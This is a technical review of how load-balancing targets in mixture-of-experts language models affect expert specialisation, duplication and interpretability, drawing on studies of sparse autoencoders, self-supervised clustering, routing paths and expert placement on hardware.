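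*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two changes meant to remove the duplicates. First, the router selects at least two experts for each vector, and only the latents with the highest activations across all the selected experts remain active. In the example above, a legal text with dates could use the law expert for its legal terms and another expert for the dates, so the law expert would no longer need its own latent for dates. Some duplication may still be useful when a vector combines concepts from more experts than the router can select.

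The second change makes the latents within an expert more distinct. It splits each latent's input weights into the average over the expert's latents and the deviation from that average, then enlarges the deviations by a learned factor. Xu and colleagues report that the full method reduces reconstruction error by 24% and redundant features by 99% compared with earlier mixture-of-experts autoencoders. Selecting more than two experts improved reconstruction little further.

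Xu and colleagues also looked at how 1,500 past-tense verbs were distributed among the experts. With one active expert per vector, the verbs were spread almost evenly over all the experts, but with several active, a small number of experts handled most of them. This happened even though the method kept the balancing loss, which trains the experts toward equal usage. The result fits the explanation that much of the duplication comes from allowing only one expert at a time. They did not test whether the freed capacity went to rare concepts.

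## Does a heavy-tailed usage target work better?

If equal usage is the wrong target because concepts differ in frequency, the obvious remedy is a heavy-tailed target, under which a few units receive many tokens and most receive few. Ayonrinde tried this with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and Assran, Balestriero and colleagues tried it with clusters of images in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022). Nobody appears to have published a test of such a target for a language model's experts, so the case for one depends on how well these two results apply to experts.

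### Quotas for latents

In a common type of sparse autoencoder, each token activates the k latents that match it best. Ayonrinde reversed this, so that each latent activates on a preset number of its best-matching tokens in the batch, as in expert choice. Every latent with a quota of at least one token therefore activates in every batch.

If a batch allows M activations in total and there are F latents, a uniform quota gives each latent M/F tokens. The alternative is a Zipf quota, which gives the latent at rank i a number of tokens

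mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

Latents are ranked by how often they fire. Ayonrinde fixed the exponent α at 1 and took the offset β, about 6.8, from the Zipf fit to existing autoencoders.

The experiments used 768-dimensional activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries were 4 to 32 times as wide, an average of 0.8% of latents were active on each token, and each batch held 1,536 tokens. In the smallest dictionary, with 3,072 latents, a uniform quota gives each latent about 12 tokens per batch. Under the Zipf quota, the first-ranked latent gets about 800 tokens, the 100th gets 58, and the last gets 2.

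Zipf quotas beat uniform quotas by more than 10% on model loss recovered. This metric measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 100% means the replacement doesn't make predictions worse. Ayonrinde reports the comparison in one sentence, without giving the two scores, the dictionary size or the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

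The set-up may also have favoured the Zipf quota. Its shape came from autoencoders that had no quotas, and Ayonrinde's procedure trains without quotas first, adding them only in a final fine-tuning stage. A Zipf quota then roughly matches the latents' existing firing rates, whereas a uniform quota would cut a latent that fires on 800 tokens per batch to 12. If the uniform version went through the same two stages, this disruption may explain some of its poor result. An autoencoder trained with uniform quotas from the start might have learned different latents that suited them better.

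The comparison also does not show that a Zipf quota is better than no quota. In the first training stage, the autoencoder has no quota and keeps the largest activations in the whole batch, regardless of token or latent. Both this version and the one with Zipf quotas recovered more loss than the ordinary type at the same sparsity, and Ayonrinde gives them the same rating for performance. The clearest advantage of the quotas was that no latents died, even in dictionaries with 16 million and 34 million latents.

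Ayonrinde also used the Zipf curve more mildly, to identify underused latents. An extra loss applies only to latents that are among the 25% least active and fire less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for their rank. It trains them to reconstruct whatever the other latents missed. This left fewer dead latents without forcing any latent to a set share of usage. A similar rule for experts could prevent collapse without constraining most experts' loads.

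### Why clustering favours equal groups

Assran and colleagues studied networks that learn from images without labels. Many of these networks are trained to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph. A network could do this trivially by giving every image the same vector, so developers add a loss term that spreads the vectors out. This term prevents collapse, as load balancing does, but Assran and colleagues proved that in several popular methods it also implicitly favors clusters of equal size.

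Their proofs show that these methods are variants of k-means, a standard procedure that divides points into a fixed number of clusters to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. This objective has no explicit term for cluster size, but because it sums errors over all points, splitting a large group can reduce the total more than keeping a small group separate.

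For example, suppose a line has a common group of 980 points, half at position 0 and half at position 2, and a rare group of 20 points at position 6. With two clusters, the correct grouping has a total squared error of 980, because each point in the common group is 1 away from its centre. Putting the points at 0 in one cluster and those at 2 and 6 in the other reduces the total to about 307. So k-means splits the common group and puts half of it with the rare one. If both groups had 500 points, the correct grouping would have the lower error, 500 compared with about 2,667.

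In some methods, the preference for uniform clusters is explicit. Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) assigns each image in varying degrees to learned cluster centres, called prototypes, and penalises any difference between the average assignment and a uniform distribution. The penalty has the same formula as the router penalty in Candocia and colleagues' simulation. SwAV uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm to enforce equal clusters in every batch. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies the same kind of constraint to experts.

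To test batches that do not suit equal clusters, Assran and colleagues first trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, and filled each batch with images from only two or eight classes instead of 960. Overall, each image was still as likely to appear as before. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 to 17.7 points for three methods that push clusters toward equal size, and by less than 1 point for two methods that do not. Balancing expert usage within each micro-batch causes a similar problem in language models when a micro-batch contains only code.

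### A concept can also disappear

To find out what a different target would change, Assran and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution in MSN's penalty with an adjustable one, q. If p̄ᵢ is the average assignment to prototype i, the penalty is proportional to

Σ p̄ᵢ log(p̄ᵢ/qᵢ), over all prototypes i

which is zero only when the average assignments match q.

One experiment tested this on greyscale photographs from ten equally common classes. Each photograph had a handwritten digit pasted into the top left corner. The digit frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, so the most common digit appeared in about 20% of images and the rarest in about 6%. With a matching power law as the target, the images with the most similar vectors showed the same digit. With a uniform target, they showed different digits because the network had discarded the information about the digit.

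So besides splitting or bundling an uneven concept, a network can ignore it and sort by something else. A router could likewise assign tokens to experts by some property that happens to divide them evenly. This would do less harm, because the rest of a language model could still represent the ignored concept, and the prediction loss would reward it for doing so. But we could then learn little about that concept from the routing record.

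### Results on natural images

For a more realistic test, Assran and colleagues used iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some of which appear far more often than others. They compared a uniform target with one that matched the true class frequencies and one that followed a generic power law with an exponent of 0.25. They also tried the power law on ImageNet, where it does not fit the data. The table gives the scores on six tasks after training (higher is better).

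| Task | iNaturalist, uniform | iNaturalist, true frequencies | iNaturalist, power law | ImageNet, uniform | ImageNet, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species (iNaturalist) | 29.1 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 41.9 | 22.0 |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 59.4 | 60.3 | 60.1 | 81.7 | 63.8 |
| Places | 36.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 54.0 | 38.3 |
| Counting objects | 69.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 74.3 | 71.4 |
| Distance, artificial scenes | 56.8 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 65.8 |
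| Distance, street scenes | 68.2 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 66.6 |

On the uneven data, the true frequencies improved every score, including a gain of 3.0 points on species. The generic power law, which requires no labels, gained 1.0 point on species and did not lower any score. On the balanced data, the same power law lowered five of the six scores, including a drop of 19.9 points on species. Its exponent of 0.25 is shallow, since the item at rank 1,000 is still 18% as common as the first, so even a mild mismatch lowered scores far more than a good match raised them. However, the ImageNet runs used a larger network, so the gains and losses aren't strictly comparable.

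Assran and colleagues also generated images to show what individual prototypes had learned from iNaturalist. With the power-law target, many prototypes corresponded to recognisable kinds of birds and plants, while with the uniform target most corresponded to textures. This is the most direct evidence that a better-matched target can make units easier to interpret, although it comes from looking at sample images rather than from a measurement.

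### Weaker targets and duplicate prototypes

A later comparison weakens the case for a heavy tail and suggests that how strongly a target is enforced may matter as much as its shape. In *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) retrained both versions of MSN on iNaturalist, this time searching for the best penalty strength for each. When they trained only a simple classifier on top of the finished network, a weak uniform target reached 43.8% on species, against 41.8% for the long-tailed one. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the long-tailed target was slightly ahead, with 64.2% against 63.5%.

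Govindarajan and colleagues also found that networks can meet a target by duplicating prototypes instead of changing their clusters. If a cluster contains 1% of the images and each prototype should receive 0.01%, a hundred identical prototypes can share the cluster and meet the target exactly. Of the 8,142 prototypes in each model, only 3,363 were distinct with the uniform target and 3,005 with the long-tailed one. In several other models with a uniform target, the prototypes with more copies tended to receive more of the images.

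This duplication is the simplest form of splitting, and with enough spare prototypes it need not change the grouping. But it leaves fewer prototypes for everything else. Both models had fewer distinct prototypes than there were species, so some species probably had to share. Duplication also makes the targets harder to compare, because the sizes of the real clusters can differ from the target the network appears to meet.

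Govindarajan and colleagues reduced the duplication directly, by adding a term that pushes prototypes apart. In a stronger model that kept its uniform target, the term raised the number of distinct prototypes from 1,804 to 7,895, and accuracy on species rose from 50.1% to 51.1% with a simple classifier. After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost the same with the term (69.3%) as without it (69.4%). A uniform target may therefore achieve some of what a heavy-tailed target is meant to achieve if the units are less redundant.

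### From latents and clusters to experts

Yang treats routing as a form of clustering, and the mathematics of an unequal target carries over easily. If qᵢ is the share of tokens meant for expert i, the standard balancing loss, leaving out its weight, becomes

Σ fᵢPᵢ/qᵢ, over all experts i

When the router's average probabilities match the loads, this loss reaches its minimum of 1 if every expert receives exactly its target share qᵢ. If every qᵢ is 1/E, it is the ordinary loss.

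At least one language model already has a loss of this kind. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a router that chooses between ordinary experts and "zero-computation" experts, which do no work on a token. The loss divides the number of selections in each group of experts by a target for that group, and the targets for the two kinds of expert can differ. But a compute budget determines this difference, not how common concepts are, and the groups of ordinary experts still have equal targets.

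Choosing the shares is the difficult part. An autoencoder has thousands of latents, so its quotas can follow a curve for thousands of concepts, but a layer with 64 experts can't do this because each expert has to cover many concepts. In the earlier example, 10,000 concepts have frequencies proportional to 1/rank. If the loads of the 64 experts are also proportional to 1/rank, each expert's share of the tokens must be about twice the frequency of the concept at its own rank, because the experts also have to handle the remaining 9,936 concepts. The first expert, for example, must receive 21.1% of the tokens.

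These loads need hardly any splitting, but they leave about 4.7 bits of bundling, compared with about 4.0 for equal loads. The busiest expert also receives 13.5 times an equal share. The earlier arrangement, in which only the seven most common concepts had their own experts, had less bundling and a smaller load on the busiest expert. So when there are far fewer experts than concepts, a good target is mostly flat, with a few larger shares for the most common concepts.

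A developer would also need to know the frequencies of those few concepts. Assran and colleagues had species labels, and Ayonrinde had trained autoencoders to measure, but in text, researchers know least about the frequencies of the most common concepts. A developer could instead let the router learn its own loads without a penalty. The router in Candocia and colleagues' simulation learned almost the correct loads this way, but in a language model, the loads of an unbalanced router partly reflect collapse.

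Uneven expert usage can also slow the hardware, which was not a factor in either experiment. An expert that receives 13.5 times an equal share of tokens may delay the whole layer if it runs on its own processor, whereas a latent that fires on half of all tokens does not delay the other latents.

### The closest tests in language models

Recent research on balancing has mostly tried to reach equal loads more accurately. In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) define a family of penalties on the router's average probabilities over all the training data. Every penalty is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and symmetric, meaning that swapping two experts leaves it unchanged. They prove that any such penalty has its only minimum at equal usage. A penalty with an unequal target must therefore lack one of these properties.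 The penalty that Assran and colleagues used is not symmetric, because it fixes in advance which prototype gets the largest share.

Teng and colleagues kept the uniform balancing loss but gave more weight in training to experts associated with high prediction loss. An expert that handles many rare, difficult concepts would learn more from each token without receiving more tokens. In their larger model, this raised the average benchmark score from 0.6625 to 0.6767. This weighting may offset some of the harm from bundling, but they did not test whether it does.

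Another approach removes the target for some tokens. *Long-tailed Distribution-aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the balancing loss for image tokens and keeps it for text tokens. The average score over six benchmarks rose by 1.2 points with each of two base models, in one case from 57.6 to 58.8. However, the method also sent the image tokens it scored as most informative to all four experts in a layer instead of two. Cai and colleagues report that removing the loss for image tokens also helped by itself.

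They kept the loss for text because they consider text tokens to be evenly distributed. They measured how strongly the router prefers some experts over others for each token. This preference was weak for most image tokens and strong for a few, while text tokens were spread evenly over the range. The measurement doesn't show how often different concepts occur in text, so it neither contradicts Zipf's law nor settles whether text would benefit from an unequal target.

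## Can equally used experts still be interpretable?

Most current mixture-of-experts models are designed to use their experts equally, so it matters whether people can interpret those experts. An expert could still be easy to describe if all its tokens share a broader concept. If they don't, the interpretable unit may be smaller than an expert, such as a neuron, or larger, such as a sequence of experts.

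### Dividing a hierarchy into equal parts

The calculations so far treated concepts as a flat list. If concepts form a tree instead, a router can sort by narrow concepts where tokens are plentiful and by broad ones where they are scarce. Suppose that half of all tokens are grammatical words. The rest are names of people (12%), places (8%) and companies (5%), and dates (10%), prices (8%) and measurements (7%). With four equally used experts, none of these seven concepts matches an expert's share of 25%. But the tree can be cut evenly by going one level down from grammatical words and one level up from everything else:

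| Expert | Tokens it receives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Articles and prepositions | 25% |
| 2 | Pronouns and auxiliary verbs | 25% |
| 3 | Names of people, places and companies | 12% + 8% + 5% |
| 4 | Dates, prices and measurements | 10% + 8% + 7% |

A person could describe each of these experts in a few words, even though some bundling remains. Knowing that a token went to the third expert doesn't reveal whether it names a person or a place. By the earlier entropy measure, 0.77 bits of bundling are left.

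The division fails if a common concept has no subtypes. If half of the tokens were copies of one symbol, always used in the same way, two experts would have to share it, and no one could name a difference between their tokens. The division also fails if rare concepts don't share a parent concept. If chess moves replaced people's names, the third expert would handle chess moves, places and companies. Concepts must also fit the experts' equal shares of tokens. If names made up 20% of tokens and numbers 30%, a sixth of the number tokens would go to the expert for names.

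Common tokens often have subtypes. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons introduced a list or a statement, some marked a data type in Python code, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses took visibly different routes through the experts.

Routers also seem to group rare words with common ones of the same kind. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained a small model with 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. One expert in the first layer handled the fairly rare words "both" and "each" together with the very common "were" and "are". Across 15 pairs that each matched a grammatical word with a content word of similar frequency, the router separated the two classes in every layer.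 However, the experts' loads were uneven, especially in the first layer, where the Gini coefficient was 0.56 (0 means equal loads, and values near 1 mean a few experts take almost all of the load). These results therefore show that routers can find coherent groups, but not that they still do so when the loads must be equal.

Even a perfect tree gives only broad descriptions of rare concepts. In the earlier example with 10,000 concepts and 64 experts, about 50 experts have to cover roughly 200 concepts each on average, so their descriptions would have to be as broad as "chemistry" or "law". That may be enough for a general overview of the model, but it won't help someone who wants to know whether the model is using a particular chemical concept.

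### A proof that balanced experts can be distinct

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao et al., February 2026) proves that experts can have perfectly equal loads while handling separate regions of the input space. The proof assumes that each token goes to one expert and that the number of tokens in the batch is a multiple of the number of experts. It sorts the tokens by their position along any chosen direction in the space of token vectors, then cuts the sorted list into equal blocks, one per expert. With 12 tokens and three experts, the first expert gets the four lowest tokens, the second gets the next four, and the third gets the rest. The regions do not overlap, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

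Hu and colleagues present this as evidence that balance can hold even when experts are strongly specialised, with internal activations at right angles to one another, but their construction doesn't use the right angles or the meaning of the tokens. It works with any direction, including one that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise. So the proof doesn't show that the parts match concepts, and neither does the argument by Guo and colleagues that any set of tokens can be halved.

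The construction also needs tokens on either side of a cut to have different positions, so it fails in the case that was hard for the tree, a very common concept whose tokens are all alike. The router that Hu and colleagues describe also can't produce three or more parallel slices. It scores each expert with only a dot product, so all its boundaries pass through the origin. Adding a bias to each expert's score would solve this.

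Their experiments are more informative than the proof. They kept the balancing loss and added one that penalises similar internal activations when several experts process the same token, and another that rewards consistent sequences of experts across neighbouring layers. In a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 64 experts, four of them active, the added losses lowered perplexity from 12.50 to 12.27 without destabilising load balancing. So developers can make balanced experts less redundant. The best method is less clear, because the losses that Guo and colleagues had proposed raised perplexity to 12.71 in the same comparison. Each expert may still process unrelated tokens, even if the experts are less redundant.

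Trained routers probably don't divide tokens into slices along an arbitrary direction. Researchers have reported that experts resembled k-means clusters of the activations, which would mean that each expert's tokens lie close together and so are likely to have related meanings. But k-means can split a large group, as in the earlier example with points on a line, so an expert that resembles a cluster may still cover only part of a concept.

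### What equal usage contributes

Equal usage gives every expert enough tokens to learn from, and it also affects how much we can infer about an input from its routing. If a router always sends the same vector to the same expert, the expert's identity carries H(expert) bits of information about the input, which is highest when loads are equal. With four experts, it is 2 bits at equal loads and 1.53 bits at loads of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%.

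Some of that information may not be about the concept. In the earlier example of four concepts, A to D, with those four frequencies, if each concept has its own expert, all 1.53 bits identify the concept. If loads are equal, A is spread over three experts, and only 1.11 of the 2 bits identify the concept. The other 0.89 bits show which part of A a token belongs to. Equal usage therefore gives more information about the input but less about the listed concepts, and the extra information is useful only if the parts of A are meaningful.

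The φ-balancing method that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026 is the most recent evidence that closer balance can go with better models. In its best version, the balancing loss before weighting is

Σ Pᵢ(log mᵢ + 1), over all experts i

where Pᵢ is the router's average probability for expert i in the current batch and mᵢ is a running average of that probability over past batches. An expert that has been busy for a long time becomes expensive to use. If one expert's running average is 0.4 and another's is 0.1, moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second lowers the loss by about 0.014.

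Chen and colleagues compared eleven penalties in otherwise identical language models. The two with the most even usage on held-out text also had the lowest prediction losses. The best penalty reached a loss of 3.084, and its largest deviation from equal usage was 0.104. A penalty based on squared probabilities reached a loss of 3.098, with a deviation of 0.610. They also fine-tuned three existing models of about 16 billion parameters each on seven benchmarks. Average scores were 2.0 to 2.7 points higher than with the standard balancing loss.

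In the two layers for which they plotted routing by text source, such as books or code, the experts had sharper preferences than under the standard loss. Balance and specialisation seem to have improved together, though the loads in those layers were mildly uneven, so some of the sharpness may have come from the imbalance. The method also balances over a long history instead of a single batch, and Qiu and colleagues had found that this alone leaves experts freer to specialise. Every model in the comparison had a uniform target, so the results show that some ways of pursuing equal usage are better than others, but not that equal usage is better than a different target.

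### Neurons inside experts

Even if an expert handles several concepts, each of its neurons might respond to only one. Herbst and colleagues tested this in 12 language models, some with experts and some with ordinary (dense) feed-forward networks. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each one from only a few neurons. Classifiers that used a single expert neuron often reached near-perfect F1 scores, while those for dense networks usually needed many more neurons to do well.

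The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 (25%), scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. The advantage did not seem to come from size alone, since OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, did better than a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

However, the test favoured experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024 candidates, while a dense model with 16 layers has 16. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

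A high score also does not guarantee that a neuron is monosemantic. It shows that the neuron separates tokens with the concept from a sample of tokens without it. If the neuron also responds to a rare second concept, few tokens in the sample will contain it, and the score will hardly drop. The 58 concepts were common enough to supply thousands of examples, so the test provides little evidence about the rare concepts that equal usage is most likely to bundle.

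Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts, using the 20 passages on which each expert had the largest effect. A second model used each description to distinguish passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most descriptions reached an F1 above 0.8. Some were narrow. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and one in OLMoE completed the rules of role-playing games.

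But such narrow descriptions are hard to reconcile with equal loads. If Qwen3-30B-A3B used its experts equally, each would process about one token in 16, and Iranian districts cannot make up that much of any general text. Either this expert has a very small load, or the description fits only the passages where the expert has the most influence. In the second case, the expert handles a bundle of concepts, and the label describes only the most prominent one.

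A causal test supports the labels only in part. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences in which the expert should help predict a certain word. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence for the labels, because OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token, so an expert with an average load is inactive 87.5% of the time.

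Chaudhari and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data, which makes it easier to see what happens inside an expert. The networks learned to compress and rebuild vectors of 100 equally frequent features. All had the same number of parameters, arranged as one dense layer or as 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension had to represent fewer features, so superposition fell. The dense network still rebuilt the data best, which suggests that avoiding superposition makes models less accurate.

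Some experts were still hard to interpret despite having less superposition. In another test with ten experts per network, 461 of 1,000 experts had no monosemantic features. When Chaudhari and colleagues assigned each expert certain features at the start of training, the number fell to 335. Features stayed separate within an expert only if they carried a large weight in the training loss. In ordinary training, common concepts carry more weight in the loss, so rare ones are the most likely to remain mixed within an expert.

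### Giving each expert its own outputs

A standard layer adds the outputs of all active experts, so even distinct experts can produce a muddled sum. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each expert reads the whole input vector but writes only to its own fixed part of the output. The paper's language model has 768 experts in each of 19 layers, and each expert writes a single output coordinate. The router picks 38 experts per token, and training includes a balancing loss with a very small weight, 0.0001.

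The first test used artificial data with 32 known hidden causes. The choice of experts carried almost as much information about the cause in a standard layer (2.97 nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits) as in the new one (3.01 nats), but each cause affected fewer output coordinates in the new layer. The routers separated the causes about equally well, but the standard layer mixed them again when it added up the outputs.

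For the language models, a judge model described each coordinate from 20 passages that strongly activated it and tested the description on 20 others. The score is 0 if the description does no better than one written for another coordinate, and 1 if it fits perfectly. The wide experts scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375 and a standard mixture-of-experts model 0.268. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model scored 0.489, so the wide experts were about as readable as latents that usually require a separate network.

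The standard model scored low, whereas Herbst and colleagues found experts easier to interpret than dense networks. The results may differ because Herbst and colleagues examined neurons inside an expert, before the layer adds up the outputs, while Mankash and colleagues examined the sum.

Readable coordinates can also help change what a model does. Mankash and colleagues copied the values of seven coordinates from a sentence about right angles into "A rectangle has four", and the predicted next word changed from "sides" to "degrees".

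The standard model predicted text much better than the more readable one, with a loss of 2.22 compared with 2.417, though it also had about a third more parameters. The readability scores come from one trained model of each kind and cover only the passages on which a coordinate was most active. An expert with an equal share would be active on about 5% of tokens, and most of those tokens would not be used to describe it.

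### Paths through several layers

A single expert may instead be too small a unit to interpret. Suppose one expert handles foods and brand names, and an expert in the next layer handles brand names and cities. Neither expert has a single meaning, but a token routed to both is probably a brand name.

Ye and colleagues found many examples of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model with 32 experts per layer. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through it and recorded each token's top-scoring expert in nine middle layers. Tokens with the same top-scoring experts in all nine layers tended to have related meanings, even across languages. One such group included "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and another included the English and Chinese words for "overseas".

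This works because successive routers sort by different properties, so each layer adds information that the previous choice did not contain. A router's scores depend only on the part of a token's vector that lies along the directions in the router's matrix. Ye and colleagues separated this part from the rest of the vector in six models. From the part the router uses, they could predict the current layer's expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. From the rest, they could predict the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time.

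To check whether routing was responsible for the meaningful groups, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer and grouped tokens that shared the same nine clusters. They did this separately for the part of the vector visible to routers, the part invisible to them, and the whole vector. In all three cases, at least 95% of the sampled groups passed an automated interpretability test. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that routing is responsible, because any division this fine produces groups that seem to make sense.

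The visible part had more varied groups. Ten tokens sampled from each group included an average of 4.3 different ones, compared with 1.1 for the invisible part, whose groups mostly repeated one word. Routing seems to capture something closer to meaning than to spelling.

Paths can be too specific to interpret. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and if no other token shares a token's path, there is no group from which to infer a meaning. Tokens with the same concept can also take many different paths. Using paths instead of experts therefore has the same tradeoff as using smaller clusters, since each group is more specific but concepts are split across more groups.

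The same is true of combinations within a layer, which is a concern for anyone who inspects experts one at a time. For example, one expert might handle chemistry and cooking and another chemistry and warfare, with only text about chemical weapons activating both. A list of typical passages for each expert would show nothing alarming, because only the pair represents the dangerous concept. Disabling either expert would also damage harmless abilities. Precise routing to combinations of experts can thus make individual experts less informative, and an auditor can't list every combination in advance.

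Experts in the same layer can also be hard to control separately. When Ternovtsii and Bilak pushed the router towards an expert for time words, the probability of such words rose by 567%. When they also pushed it towards a geography expert in the same layer, the rise was only 41%. When they instead paired the time expert with a number expert in a different layer, the rise was 513%. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the interference to their steering method, which shifts the scores of all experts in a layer at once, rather than to overlap in what the experts represent.

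### Very many small experts

Designs with very many small experts, such as MONET, aim to reduce bundling more directly, but storing a separate matrix for each of N experts takes N × I × O parameters, where I and O are the sizes of the input and output vectors. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) makes such designs practical by building all the matrices from shared factors. One version takes only R × (N + I + O) parameters, where R is a chosen number. A GPT-2 model with 256 experts per layer then needs 57 million parameters for its experts instead of 14.5 billion.

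The paper measures how bundling changes with the number of experts in image models fine-tuned on ImageNet. It switches off one expert at a time and records the share of accuracy lost on each of the 1,000 classes. An expert gets a polysemanticity score of 0 if switching it off removes all accuracy on one class and affects no other. The score is 1 if switching it off removes all accuracy on two classes, and almost 1 if it barely affects any class. The average score fell steadily in two image models as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. With 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256, many experts handled a single class or a group of similar ones.

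This is the clearest evidence that adding experts reduces bundling, but the conditions were favourable because the experiment had neither heavy-tailed concept frequencies nor pressure towards uniform usage. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, and 1,024 experts are enough to give each class its own. The method also had no balancing loss, so nothing forced the loads to be equal.

The average may also understate splitting, because it includes only experts whose removal changes the accuracy on some class. If several experts share a class so thoroughly that the others can compensate for the loss of any one, the average excludes each of them. Partial sharing does count against an expert, since one whose removal eliminates only half of a class's accuracy scores 0.5. The falling average therefore suggests that splitting was not severe among the experts that remained.

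For language, the model by Ternovtsii and Bilak comes closer to the limit. Each of its 8,192 experts reads one direction in the token's vector and writes one direction to the output, much like a latent in a sparse autoencoder. Ternovtsii and Bilak call such experts monosemantic by construction, but when they inspected the ten words that each expert promoted most, only about 15% of the experts had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words for "before" and "after". Another 8% turned one kind of input into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% collected very common tokens and fragments. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic, so a single direction can evidently still serve several concepts.

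The same model shows signs of splitting. Automatic grouping found 36 experts that promoted small whole numbers, 18 for recent years and 13 for auxiliary verbs. Five groups dealt with numbers, including one for 11 to 18 and another for ordinal words such as "third". Some of this splitting is the harmless kind, into subtypes a person can name. The 36 experts for small numbers look more like duplicates, although they may be spread over eight layers, which would leave only four or five in each.

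Splitting of this kind makes it harder to control a concept through a single expert. Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking an expert for numbers had no measurable effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router rarely chose this expert for their test prompts, as one would expect if many other experts do similar work.

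Under a uniform usage target, adding experts splits common concepts further. In the earlier example with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the most common concept would need 105 of 1,024 experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an extreme case in which bundling causes no interference. If at most five of 100 features are ever present together, a layer can have one expert for every possible set of five, and each expert can represent its features without superposition. This takes about 75 million experts, and every feature is split across 3.8 million of them.

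## How can a model be trained and run without equal expert usage?

Balancing has two purposes, and neither requires experts to receive equal shares of tokens. For the hardware, developers can spread the work evenly over processors and let the experts' loads differ. For training, they can make sure that no expert goes idle.

Training a model towards uniform expert usage does not guarantee equal usage afterwards. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, measured loads in DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer, while it processed German PDF files. The busiest expert received more than 27 times the average load in one layer and about 2.5 times the average in another. Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, argue that mild imbalance is natural and even desirable, because a batch of mathematics should mostly use the experts that specialise in it. Anyone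 who runs a large model on many processors therefore needs a way to handle uneven loads, however the developers trained it.

### Balancing processors instead of experts

When a processor holds several experts, its speed depends on their combined load. Suppose eight experts receive 22%, 18%, 15%, 13%, 12%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the tokens, and four processors hold two experts each. Pairing the busiest expert with the least busy, the second busiest with the second least busy, and so on gives every processor 25% of the tokens, even though the busiest expert receives more than seven times as many as the least busy.

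This method is called expert placement. *Towards MoE Deployment* (Huang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version that uses past loads. The paper reports that in a language model with 512 experts, some experts received no tokens on certain kinds of text. The busy experts tended to stay busy from one batch to the next, so past loads were useful for predicting later ones.

Developers can also train the model to balance load across processors instead of experts. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a separate loss for each kind of balance. With only the processor loss, the router can divide tokens among the experts on one processor however unequally. If eight processors hold the 64 experts of the earlier example, each processor should receive 12.5% of the tokens. The most common concept, at 10.2%, then fits in a single expert, and no concept needs splitting.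 However, the other seven experts on that processor are left with 2.3% of the tokens, so each averages about a fifth of what it would receive under equal usage.

The benefit shrinks as developers add processors. With 64 processors and one expert on each, balancing processors is the same as balancing experts. Zhao and colleagues also found that placement worked less well as they went from 48 to 96 processors.

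### Copying busy experts

Placement fails when one expert has more work than a single processor should do. In the uneven DeepSeek-R1 layer, the busiest expert had about a tenth of the load. With 64 processors, the one holding this expert would have nearly seven times the average load even if it held no other experts. The usual solution is replication, which puts copies of the expert on several processors and divides its tokens among them.

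A replica has the same weights as the original expert, so the output is the same whichever copy processes a token. If 64 processors run the 64-expert example, the most common concept needs seven processors with or without a uniform target. The target makes the concept occupy seven experts that each learn their own weights, whereas replication can give it seven copies of one expert, leaving a researcher only one set of weights to interpret. But the copies can't learn different things about the concept, which might have improved predictions.

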